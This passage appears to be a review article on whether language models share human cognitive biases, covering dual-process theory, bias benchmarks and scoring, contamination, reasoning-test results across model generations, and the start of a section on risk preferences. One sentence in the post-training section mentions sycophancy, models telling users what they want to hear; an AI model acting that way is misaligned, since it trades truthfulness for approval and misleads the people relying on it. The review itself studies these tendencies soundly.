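# Do language models mirror human irrationality as well as human reasoning?

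## The question and the concepts it needs

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage will continue. Developers build these models from enormous collections of human writing, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Psychologists and computer scientists have given the models many of the tests originally designed for people. At first they mostly wanted to know whether a model could reason at all. Once it was clear that models could do a fair amount of reasoning, researchers also asked whether models make the mistakes that people make. Psychologists know a lot about how people go wrong, and it would be useful to know whether any of that knowledge applies to a model that gives advice or acts on someone's behalf.

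Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) observed in *Kernels of Selfhood* that the reasoning abilities of language models match the rational, deliberative side of human nature, but that it was unclear whether models would also "mimic a broader spectrum of human psychological tendencies". They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write essays for or against Vladimir Putin. Its later ratings of him shifted towards the position it had argued, and the shift was larger when the prompt had offered it a choice of essay. Steven Lehr concluded that models also pick up some of the less rational parts of human psychology.

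The phrase "rational and deliberative" runs together two properties that often come apart.

### Slow thinking and right answers

Deliberative processing is slow, stepwise, effortful thinking. An answer is rational if it meets a rational standard, which is a rule such as logic, Bayes' law (which fixes how far new evidence should change a probability) or expected utility (which weighs the value of each outcome by its probability). Both deliberative and fast thinking can produce answers that meet or violate such a standard.

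Any educated adult knows at once that half of $100 is $50. This example of thinking that is fast and right comes from *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023), which also describes a choice between two trays of marbles, where drawing a red marble wins a prize. The small tray holds ten marbles, one of them red, and the large tray holds a hundred, nine of them red. People often choose the large tray because it has more red marbles, which is fast and wrong, since it offers a 9% chance of winning and the small tray offers 10%. Someone who works out the two ratios and then picks the small tray is slow and right.

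For slow and wrong there is the smoker. Leon Festinger, the social psychologist who published the theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957, imagined a smoker who learns that the habit is dangerous. Mahzarin Banaji, who led the Putin study with Lehr, described the likely reaction in Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025): the smoker finds fault with the evidence, or remembers a grandmother who is ninety and smokes all day. None of this is hasty. It can take real ingenuity, all of it spent on a conclusion that the smoker had already reached. (The mistake, strictly, lies in the smoker's view of the evidence. A person could accept the evidence in full and smoke anyway.)

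So a long chain of reasoning doesn't prove that an answer is sound, nor does a quick answer indicate bias. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* reviews experiments that support the second point. In these experiments, people answer quickly and then get time to think again. The vast majority of those who end with the analytical answer had already given it the first time.

### Errors of calculation and motivated tendencies

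The marble chooser and the smoker differ in another way. Nobody wants the worse odds, but the marble chooser overlooked the total number of marbles in each tray, and will presumably switch trays without regret on seeing the fractions. This is a simple case of cognitive bias, a systematic shift in judgment or choice caused by something irrelevant under the rational standard. Here, the irrelevant factor is the number of red marbles by itself.

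A motivated tendency is a shift that, in people, is explained by a goal such as staying consistent, thinking well of oneself or winning approval. Lehr and colleagues give the example of an opponent of single-payer healthcare who agrees, as a favour, to write an argument for it. Such a person often likes the policy better afterwards. Psychologists would expect little or no shift if an employer had ordered the argument, because the order would explain why the person wrote it. When the choice seems free, the writer has to reconcile the argument with their earlier opinion. Theorists disagree about the mechanism. Some say the mismatch is uncomfortable, while others say people infer their opinions from what they do. But Lehr and colleagues read all the major theories as relying on a sense of self and of choice.

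The difference matters for prediction, because better arithmetic should remove errors of calculation but gives no particular reason to expect a motivated tendency to go away. A more intelligent smoker, for example, may find better objections to the evidence.

Applied to a model, "motivated" refers to a pattern that a goal explains in people. Whether anything like a goal produces the same pattern in a model is a separate question. Lehr and colleagues themselves raise a more mundane explanation, the context effect, in which earlier text in a conversation influences later answers, whoever wrote that text. After a page of praise for Putin, a model is more likely to continue with praise, even if it has no self to defend. They argue that the context effect cannot account for the influence of apparent choice.

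### Two systems, and the trouble with them

Much of the research on human biases draws on dual-process theory, which holds that people have two kinds of thinking, one quick and intuitive, the other slow and reflective. Daniel Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made the labels System 1 and System 2 famous for these. In the popular version of the theory, System 1 produces biased answers and System 2 corrects them when a person makes the effort to use it.

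By analogy, a language model's immediate reply might correspond to System 1 and its written-out reasoning to System 2. If this analogy holds, bias should shrink as the model deliberates more, a testable prediction that Kraishan (2026) draws in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*.

The popular version claims much more than careful defenders of the theory accept. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) call it a fallacy that intuitive processes always cause bias and reflective ones always produce the correct response. They also dropped the "System" labels, which suggest that exactly two brain systems are responsible, and returned to "Type 1" and "Type 2". They define Type 2 thinking as thinking that uses working memory, the small store in which people hold whatever they are thinking about, and that lets a person consider a supposition without mistaking it for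 fact. Speed, consciousness and correctness often accompany one type or the other, but they are not part of either definition.

The main criticism is that the features said to accompany each type of thinking need not occur together. Textbook lists put fast, automatic, unconscious, associative and biased on one side, and slow, controlled, conscious, rule-based and correct on the other. *Dual Process Theory* points out that this assumes a lot, since six such pairs allow 64 combinations and only two fit the lists. Real cases mix features from both sides. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Asked the price of the ball, nearly everyone thinks of ten cents first, though the answer is five. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, an essay on the critics' case, explains that this response is both uncontrollable and intentional,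 two features that the standard lists put on opposite sides. It is uncontrollable because no experiment has stopped the wrong figure from coming to mind, and intentional because it comes only to someone who is trying to solve the problem.

Evans and Stanovich reply that the objection works only against a theory that treats every listed feature as necessary, and theirs does not. *The Insidious Number Two* (2018) similarly argues that a dual-process theory could rest on a single distinction. The reply seems fair, but a theory with so few commitments also predicts less. De Neys raises a further objection. Dual-process explanations of bias usually assume that when intuition and logic conflict, a person can reach the logical answer only by deliberating. De Neys calls this assumption exclusivity, and he reviews the evidence and finds no solid ground for it.

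A language model's written chain of reasoning resembles working memory in one respect, since it holds intermediate results for later use. This resemblance does not establish whether the final answer meets the rational standard. The two-system picture is a good source of hypotheses about models, but it gives researchers little reason to believe any of them before testing them.

### Shortcuts that pay

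Other critics dispute the standard of rationality rather than the process. The ecological view, whose best-known advocate is the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, holds that a rule of thumb works in some environments and fails in others, so it is neither rational nor irrational in itself. If both of De Neys's trays had held the same number of white marbles, "take the tray with more reds" would have been the right rule. Resource-rational accounts also consider the time and effort that thinking takes. The hasty chooser's chance of winning is one percentage point lower, so for a $10 prize the expected loss is ten cents, and a person can sensibly decide that saving this amount isn't worth the effort of comparing fractions. On this view, some biases are the occasional failures of a policy that is good overall for a creature with little time and a small working memory.

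This defence does not transfer to models as it stands. *CogBias* (2026), a benchmark for biases in models, attributes human heuristics to evolution and scarce resources, and the similar patterns in models to statistical correlations in training data. If so, a model that picks the large tray has picked up a human habit without the trade-off that justified it. This contrast may be a little too sharp, because a model also does a limited amount of computing for each word, and training could well favour rules that take little computation and mostly work. But the defence appeals to specifically human limits, and a shortcut that suits those limits may suit a model badly.

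### How a model acquires its habits

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer has the model predict the next word across a vast body of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. The text includes logic textbooks as well as people defending bad purchases. It also includes psychology papers that describe biases as biases, but these may not teach a model to avoid them. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) put scientific reports of loss aversion (the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains) into the prompts of two models. When a report described a stronger bias, the model's own choices tended to show a stronger bias too. This is only indirect evidence about pretraining, because the reports were in the prompts rather than the training data.

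A pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually in two steps. In instruction tuning, the model is trained on requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and further training makes the kinds they preferred more likely. Both steps could introduce human habits. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) observes that instruction data often contain human-written reasoning and decisions. People who compare answers may favour the one that agrees with them, and early discussions of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, traced it to training for approval over truthfulness. Post-training could equally remove human habits if people prefer careful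 answers.

Itzhak and colleagues describe a dispute over where a model's biases come from. A bias might already be latent in the pretrained model and appear only when tuning teaches the model to answer questions, or the tuning data might introduce it.

Developers give reasoning models additional training to write out a chain of intermediate steps, called the reasoning trace, before answering. Users can often limit the trace's length. Much of this training uses mathematics and programming problems, because a computer can check the answers and reward the correct ones. This kind of reward is directly relevant to the marble trays but has no obvious bearing on how far a rating of a politician should move after an essay about him.

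### Four rival answers

**Broad mirroring** is the view that models reproduce human tendencies in general, including irrational ones. The simplest argument for it is that all the training material comes from humans. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) think human biases probably enter models for this reason. Sceptics have long replied that human drives evolved, so we should not expect them in a machine that never faced the same evolutionary pressures. Lehr and colleagues answer that a drive may not need to evolve again in the machine. If language carries enough of the drive's pattern, a system that learns to imitate language may acquire something that works like the drive. This explains how broad mirroring could be true, but how much of human psychology language carries is an empirical question.

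On the **rational-only view**, models acquired human reasoning ability without the biases, or lose the biases as they improve. Yechiam and Tarabeih recount the early argument that if the patterns in text include the laws of probability, a model that learns them should be far more rational about money than people are. Researchers soon found human-like biases in many domains, but the view has since regained some support because newer models do better. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models, on classic cognitive tests, no longer make the bias-related errors that earlier studies found. A known weakness of that evidence is contamination, the presence of a test or its answer in the training text. A model that has seen the bat-and-ball problem many times may have learned only how to answer that problem.

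**Selective mirroring** says that models reproduce some human biases and not others, in a pattern that can be described. Yechiam and Tarabeih propose that models copy human preferences less when doing so means giving up more expected value. They told the models about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchange one to one, and added that people nonetheless prefer one of them. The models then chose between a lottery, which paid 10 in one currency or the other with equal chances, and a safe sum in a single currency. Both GPT-4o and Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, leaned towards the safe sum when it was in the popular currency. This preference weakened as the safe sum fell, most markedly at 5, where taking it meant giving up half the expected value.

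The last answer is that the errors are **machine-specific**, meaning that they are systematic but result from how developers build and train models, and have no human counterpart. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* cites an earlier study of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, in which many wrong answers had nothing to do with the bias under test. The model made arithmetic mistakes, reasoned correctly but gave a wrong answer, or reasoned incorrectly but gave a correct one. People rarely work out a sum correctly on paper and then give a different number.

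The four answers lead to different expectations.

| Answer | Direction of errors | Size of errors | Larger models | More deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad mirroring | Human direction, for cognitive biases and motivated tendencies alike | Close to human | Bias persists, or grows as imitation improves | Same effect as in people: fewer slips of calculation, little change in motivated tendencies |
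| Rational-only view | No consistent direction in the errors that remain | Small | Bias shrinks towards zero | Bias shrinks towards zero |
| Selective mirroring | Human direction for some kinds, absent or reversed for others | Differs by kind | Some kinds fade and others stay | Helps with some kinds only |
| Machine-specific errors | Unrelated to the human direction, sometimes opposite to it | Anything, including very large | Depends on design and training more than on size | No general rule; may leave errors alone or add new ones |

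A single bias in a single model settles very little here. Broad mirroring predicts a human-like anchoring effect, for example, but most versions of selective mirroring also allow one. Selective mirroring can fit almost any mixed set of results after the fact, so it is tested only if someone specifies the pattern in advance. More than one row can also be partly true, since a model could copy one human bias and make a mechanical error somewhere else. Some findings fall between rows. Lehr and colleagues found shifts in the human direction that were much larger than those in human experiments, which simple mirroring would not predict.

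### How researchers measure a bias

Some tests are belief tasks, which have a correct answer about the world, so researchers can mark the responses directly. Others are preference tasks, in which the respondent only indicates a preferred option. For example, there is no correct share of a budget to spend on advertising, so a single answer cannot reveal a bias. Researchers usually solve this by asking twice, once with the biasing element and once without.

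Malberg and colleagues built the largest collection of such pairs up to that time. One pair tests for anchoring, in which an arbitrary number shifts a later estimate toward it. In the control version, a marketing manager at a telecommunications company must allocate a budget to promote a new service package on social media, and the model picks one of eleven options from 0% to 100%. The treatment version adds only a question asking whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. The model receives each version separately. If its answers differ systematically, the number 87 is the only thing in the prompts that could have caused the difference.

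To build a benchmark of such pairs, the researchers chose 30 biases from a published chart of 188, taking ones that the management literature mentions often and that they could test in a model. They had GPT-4o write 200 scenarios, covering eight managerial jobs in each of 25 industries, and then five tests for every combination of bias and scenario, for a total of 30,000. A manual check of 300 tests found three with flaws that might affect the logic. They then ran the tests on 20 models from eight developers. Each of the 30 biases appeared in at least some models, and most average scores pointed in the human direction. Two pointed strongly the other way, those for status-quo bias (models leaned towards change) and the disposition effect (investors' habit of selling winners and holding on to losers). Neither a model's size nor its general ability was clearly related to how biased it was. These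 results count against the rational-only view, but only for models available in 2024, which newer generations have long since overtaken.

The score used here for such pairs is the one that Kraishan applied to a selection of the same tests:

s = k(μT − μC)/(n − 1)

Here μC is the mean option number a model chooses in the control version over repeated runs, μT is the mean in the treatment version, and n is the number of options. Dividing by n − 1, the largest possible shift, keeps the score between −1 and 1. The factor k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the model's choices shift in the same direction as people's.

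Suppose the control mean is 4 on the eleven-point scale, which corresponds to 30% of the budget, and the anchor is high, so people would move up and k is +1. A model whose mean with the anchor is 6 scores (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2, and one whose mean is 2 scores −0.2. The two models are equally susceptible, since the irrelevant number moved their answers by the same distance, but the second moved away from the anchor, which people do not do. Researchers who reported only the sizes of the scores would treat the models as alike. If they averaged the signed scores instead, they would get zero and might conclude that the bias had disappeared.

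Noise also inflates scores that record size without sign. Malberg and colleagues included a baseline that picked options at random. Its signed scores averaged about zero, as expected, but its absolute scores averaged 0.54, higher than the average for any of the 20 models. Kraishan reduces the problem by averaging ten runs of each version before taking the difference.

Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. Malberg and colleagues, in the most common form of their measure, divide the shift by the larger of the two answers, while Kraishan divides it by the length of the scale. Under Malberg and colleagues' method, a move from 4 to 6 scores 0.33, but an equal move from 4 to 2 scores −0.5.

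Any such score assumes that the added element is irrelevant, which the arithmetic cannot establish. The ecological critics would want to examine this assumption closely. When a colleague asks a manager whether she means to spend more than 87%, she may reasonably suspect that the colleague has a reason for choosing that figure. In the benchmark, a random generator picks the number, but the prompt does not include that information. A model that shifts its answer upwards may be treating the question as people normally treat questions from someone who knows the business.

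## Reasoning tests given to successive models

Many of the tasks psychologists use to study belief have a correct answer and one wrong answer that immediately occurs to most people. A model that fails such a task may give that wrong answer or a different one, so researchers can check whether its errors resemble human errors. They have run these tests on models from GPT-1 to the commercial systems of 2026, and the results changed so much between generations that a finding about "language models" means little without a date.

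### GPT-3 and the famous problems

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave an early OpenAI model twelve short problems from the psychology literature. In one of them, a woman called Linda is outspoken, bright and politically active. People tend to judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and an active feminist than that she is a bank teller. The first cannot be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. GPT-3 made the same mistake. It also gave the tempting wrong answer to all three sums in the Cognitive Reflection Test, including the bat-and-ball problem.

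GPT-3 did better than most people on the Wason card problem. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the task is to choose which to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one face has an even number on the other. Only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, so the right cards are A and 7. Most people choose A and 4, but GPT-3 chose A and 7.

GPT-3 got six of the twelve problems right, and Binz and Schulz classed all twelve answers as human-like. They counted an answer as human-like if it was either correct or a common human mistake. This is not strong evidence that the model broadly mirrors human reasoning, because a perfect reasoner would also have scored twelve out of twelve.

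Binz and Schulz then made small changes to the problems. When they listed the same four cards in the order 4, 7, A and K, GPT-3 turned over A and K. Another problem states that 15% of a city's cabs are blue and 85% are green. Asked how likely it was that the cab in an accident was black, GPT-3 answered 20%. When they wrote that the bat costs a dollar more than the bat, it still priced the ball at ten cents. A hurried person might also miss that change, but few people would probably give a 20% chance to a colour of cab that the problem rules out. Binz and Schulz suspected that GPT-3's training text had included the famous versions of the problems, or close variants.

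### Ten models from one developer

In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave 200 new problems to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4. They prepared new problems because three copied from a published test would be too few for statistical analysis and too easy to memorise. They also gave each of 455 people a sample of four problems.

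The new problems included 150 modeled on the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the question is when the cave was half full. The tempting answer is 30 days, but the correct answer is 59, because the last doubling takes the cave from half full to full. The researchers sorted the answers into correct ones, tempting wrong ones and everything else.

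| Respondent | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |

Models earlier and smaller than curie gave the tempting wrong answer less than 5% of the time, mostly because they did not understand the question. GPT-1, for example, answered one question with "a lot". Curie answered 15% of the questions correctly, but more by luck than by arithmetic, since nearly all of its correct answers came on a type of problem that can be solved by repeating the most frequent number in the question. As the models grew, they gave fewer nonsensical answers and made the human error more often, and davinci-003 made it considerably more often than people did. The error nearly disappeared with ChatGPT.

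The remaining 50 problems were semantic illusions, which are questions with a hidden false assumption. The best known is "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", when it was Noah who took them. The pattern held for these problems too, although they need no mathematics. Davinci-003 went along with the false assumption 72% of the time, compared with 64% for people, and caught it only 18% of the time. ChatGPT-3.5 caught it 74% of the time and ChatGPT-4 88%.

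Most of ChatGPT's improvement over older models did not depend on writing out its reasoning. Some written reasoning appeared in 97% of ChatGPT-3.5's answers to the sums and 85% of ChatGPT-4's, whereas older models rarely worked the problems out on the page. But when the researchers demanded the shortest possible answer with no explanation, ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly. ChatGPT-4's accuracy fell from 95% to 88%, and the share of its answers that were the tempting one rose from 0% to 10%.

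For davinci-003 written steps did help, though less than the drop in human-like errors suggests. Told to use algebra, it gave the tempting answer 29% of the time instead of 80%. Its correct answers rose from 5% to 28%, but its other wrong answers rose even more, from 15% to 43%. A researcher who counted only human-like errors would have reported a great success. (Experiments that control the amount of deliberation more finely came later, with reasoning models.)

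Davinci-003 improved most when Hagendorff and colleagues put solved problems of the same type before each new one. With 30 examples, its accuracy on problems like the bat and ball rose from 0% to 78%. They therefore thought ChatGPT had probably seen enough similar problems in training to answer them without working through them. They found this less plausible for the semantic illusions, which have little in common with one another. They could not settle the question because OpenAI publishes little about how it trains its models.

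### Believable conclusions

People also make mistakes on syllogisms, even when the question contains no trick. A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Many people call this one valid: all students read; some people who read also write essays; therefore some students write essays. Far fewer accept an argument of the same form with one term changed: all students read; some people who read are professors; therefore some students are professors. Both arguments are invalid, because the readers in the second premise need not be students.

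Both arguments are invalid. In a town with two students who read but never write essays, and a journalist who does both, it is true that all students read and that some readers write essays, but false that some students write essays. An argument of this form can therefore have true premises and a false conclusion, so it is invalid whatever its terms mean. People who accept the essay version have judged the argument by its believable conclusion instead of its logic. This is an example of a content effect, in which people reason better when the subject matter supports the logical answer and worse when it conflicts with it. In a classic human experiment, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

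*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) tested people and several models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2, on the same problems, which were newly written so that the models would not have seen them in training. People and models made few errors on simple comparisons, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas. On syllogisms, people and every model were more accurate when an argument's validity matched the believability of its conclusion. The models' main error, like people's, was accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion sounded true.

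The results were similar for Wason's card problem. People do much better on it when the rule is a familiar social one. For instance, if the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be 21 or older, they must decide whom to check among a person with a beer, one with a soda, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old. (The answer is the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.) Realistic rules significantly helped people and three of the models, and the effect was marginally significant for two more models. The models generally outscored people on this task, but the content still affected their performance.

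Lampinen and colleagues also compared people and models on individual problems. Syllogisms that were hard for people tended to be hard for models, even after controlling for whether content and logic agreed. This is better evidence of mirroring than similar average scores, which two different processes could easily produce.

Later models show less belief bias. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. On average, the models were 10.8 percentage points more accurate when a conclusion's believability matched its validity than when the two conflicted. The gap was below 2 points for the best models and 46.9 for the worst.

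The large gaps are hard to interpret. Half the problems used invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons", and the scoring grouped their conclusions with unbelievable ones. By the paper's totals, a model that rejected every argument would be right on 64 of the 82 agreeing problems and 20 of the 78 conflicting ones, a gap of 52 points even though belief played no part. Some of the weaker models may therefore just have been too ready to reject arguments. The result for the strongest models is safer because some of them judged validity perfectly, so content had no effect on their accuracy.

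Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026, when SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing, included a contest on it. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), which describes one entry, explains the scoring. The organisers measured the content effect (CE) by averaging two gaps in accuracy, one between valid and invalid arguments and the other between plausible and implausible ones. They then divided each system's overall accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + CE), so a system kept its full score only if it had neither gap. Other researchers have looked for the cause of the effect inside the models, as in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025).

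### From better scores to rationality

These results don't establish that newer models are simply rational, mainly because of contamination: the models may have seen test problems such as the bat and ball in their training data. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), the preprint of the ChatGPT study, nevertheless describes ChatGPT and GPT-4 as performing "in a hyperrational manner".

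A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00 and the pair costs 2x + 1.00. Setting this equal to 1.10 gives x = 0.05. (If the ball cost ten cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.) If the pair instead costs $2.60 and the bat costs $1.80 more than the ball, the same algebra gives 40 cents. A third version removes the trap by saying that the pair costs $1.10 and the bat costs $1.00, so it is easy to see that the ball costs ten cents.

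| How the respondent gets an answer | Original | New numbers | Trap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts one number from the other | 10¢, wrong | 80¢, wrong | 10¢, right |
| Remembers that the answer is five cents | 5¢, right | 5¢, wrong | 5¢, wrong |
| Remembers to subtract and then halve | 5¢, right | 40¢, right | 5¢, wrong |
| Works it out from what the problem states | 5¢, right | 40¢, right | 10¢, right |

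The original problem cannot show whether a model is reasoning or remembering. Changing the numbers detects a memorized answer but not a memorized method. Removing the trap detects both, and in that version the answer people would carelessly give is correct.

Several studies have changed the wording or numbers of reasoning tests. In *Do Large Language Models reason like us?*, Yax, Anlló and Palminteri tested models on new versions of the Cognitive Reflection Test and the Linda problem. The oldest models could not produce sensible answers. Intermediate ones were misled by the problems much as people are, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 did better than people. Hagendorff and colleagues had found the same progression with their own new problems, so the improvement cannot be only recall of published answers.

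But the models resembled people less than the averages suggest. Of about a dozen models, only a few came near human rates of correct answers and tempting wrong ones, and the rest were far better or far worse. The questions people found hardest were not necessarily the hardest for the models. This seems at odds with what Lampinen and colleagues found for syllogisms, though the different tasks and models may explain it. When Yax, Anlló and Palminteri retested ChatGPT and GPT-4 a few months later, they got different results, not always better ones, probably because OpenAI had altered the models without announcing it.

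In *A Peek into Token Bias*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) called a model's dependence on familiar wording "token bias". They changed superficial details of problems like the Linda problem while keeping the logic the same, and concluded that the models were not yet genuine reasoners.

Removing the trap altogether hurts models' performance more. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected well-known puzzles and made them trivially easy. The models of the time excelled at the originals but tended to fail the easy versions, often in ways that suggested they had memorised the originals. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) reports similar failures on school-level problems with one condition subtly changed. Scores often fell by more than half, and often by more than 60% for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini-high, two leading reasoning models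 of that period.

A model might reasonably treat an odd change as a typing error and answer the question the user seemed to mean. The experimenters tested this by adding an assurance that the problems were correct and that the model should follow them literally. Mistral-Large-2's accuracy on the changed problems rose from 18% to 23%, still far below the 62% it had scored on the originals without the assurance. Treating changes as typing errors therefore explains only a little of the failure, at least for that model.

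### The tests of 2026

The most direct evidence on newer models comes from *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (June 2026). Its main experiment is less encouraging than its remark that the classic errors have gone. It tested models from eight developers, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, each with and without written reasoning. The models scored an average of 0.96 out of 1 on 50 textbook probability problems. They averaged 0.59 on 20 problems chosen because intuition misleads people, and the best model scored 0.84 on these.

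Some of that difference must come from the problems themselves, since people would also do worse on the second set. A comparison within the set is more informative. The models' scores were almost perfect on classic paradoxes in their familiar form but fell by over 20% on average when the same paradoxes were disguised. The true effect of disguise may be larger, because the stronger models sometimes recognized the original paradox and named it.

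One of the changed problems reverses the answer to the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a sheep, and the contestant may then switch. Switching wins two times in three. In the changed version, the contestant wants one particular sheep, which belongs to a billionaire, and the host cannot tell it from the ordinary sheep. The host opens a door and reveals the ordinary sheep, and the contestant now does better by not switching.

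The contestant should now stay. The chance of having picked the billionaire's sheep was one in three, and the host would then have had to reveal the ordinary one. The chance of having picked the car was also one in three, but the host could then have revealed either sheep and would have revealed the ordinary one only half the time. (If the contestant had picked the ordinary sheep, the host could not have revealed it.) The odds are 1/3 to 1/6, so staying wins two times in three. Several models advised switching, which is the right answer to the original problem. People usually make a different error, which is to think that switching makes no difference.

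Human-like errors have not vanished either. In *DERELAB*, a benchmark published in August 2026, models drew a conclusion and then received evidence against it. They showed statistically significant confirmation bias, a tendency to keep an earlier belief despite contrary evidence, in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. GPT-5.1 had a bias score of 0.94 on rules that allow exceptions and 0.25 on simpler problems about which properties a thing inherits from its category.

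GPT-5-mini correctly answered that new evidence weakened the conclusion 95.4% of the time, but its verdict on the conclusion was right only 20.3% of the time. This would seem stubborn in a person, but in a model it could equally be an effect of having its own earlier verdict in the context.

How biased a model appears therefore depends heavily on the test. In *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini beat a human control group on Wason's cards in every condition except ChatGPT in Russian. But when the same models estimated word frequencies, they showed signs of the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) conclude that biases removed in one context often return in another.

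The rational-only view thus has good support from the classic tests but only weak support from other problems. A model's score on a famous problem is a rather weak predictor of how it will handle an unfamiliar one.

### Errors that follow the probability of text

*(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) is the source of the claim that language models' mistakes are mostly unlike human ones. Human-like errors made up only 21.7% of GPT-3.5's answers, the highest share of any model tested. GPT-4 gave human-like answers in 73.3% of cases, but that figure, like Binz and Schulz's twelve out of twelve, includes correct answers as well as human-like errors.

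*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) proposes a general account of the errors peculiar to language models. It starts from the problem a system developed to solve, which shapes what the system does well. For example, Clark's nutcracker, a bird that stores thousands of seeds a year, has a better spatial memory than related birds that depend less on stored food. Language models developed to predict the next word of internet text, so they should be more accurate when the task is common and the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even when correctness doesn't depend on probability. The probability of the input should matter too, though less. The paper tests these predictions on GPT-4.

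| Task | What varied | Accuracy, common or probable case | Accuracy, rare or improbable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a simple cipher | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | How common the variant is | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding in a simple cipher | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

The individual errors are strange. In a shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, by far the most common online, GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something not being exactly planned from the beginning. With a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". It counted 30 letters correctly, but when there were 29, a number that appears less often in text, it also answered 30. It could multiply by 9/5 and add 32,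 which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it could not multiply by 7/5 and add 31, a calculation that is equally hard for a person with pencil and paper.

This account can also explain some of the evidence for mirroring. A believable conclusion is usually more probable as text than an unbelievable one, so a model that favours probable text will show a content effect without holding any belief about students or professors. The two explanations lead to different answers only where human intuition and probable text disagree, as in the bat-and-ball problem with its trap removed. People would get that version right, but the text that usually follows those words is "five cents". Models' failures on such trivialised puzzles favour McCoy and colleagues' explanation. If they are right, models should also score best on the most famous tests, and later models do.

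Better reasoning reduced these effects but, at least at first, did not remove them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. It had almost no trouble with rare versions of easy tasks, scoring 99.9% when asked to form acronyms from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. On an alphabetical sorting task made harder by starting every word with the letter i, o1 also did worse at sorting in reverse order than in alphabetical order.

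In its hidden reasoning, o1 also used more text to reach improbable answers, and far more for the rare acronyms than for the common ones, although its accuracy on the two was nearly the same. McCoy and colleagues suggest that probability could bias how the model writes each step or how it chooses among possible chains of steps, since a chain that ends in a familiar answer may look more plausible. Either bias would fit the advice to switch doors that several models gave in 2026.

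## Choices about risk, loss and moral harm

Preference tasks, unlike most of the reasoning tests, have no correct answers. A cautious person and a bold one can disagree about whether a sure $500 is better than a 50% chance of $1,000, and both be rational. Expected utility theory allows any degree of caution, but it does not allow a person's caution to change with how the same outcomes are described.

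### Two gambles with the same outcomes

In 1979 Kahneman and the psychologist Amos Tversky published a pair of choices that most people make inconsistently. In the first, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, the person receives $2,000 and then chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Most people take the sure $500 in the first choice but gamble in the second.

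| Starting gift | Final amount with the sure option | Final amount with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,000 + $500 = $1,500 | $2,000 or $1,000, equally likely |
| $2,000 | $2,000 − $500 = $1,500 | $1,000 or $2,000, equally likely |

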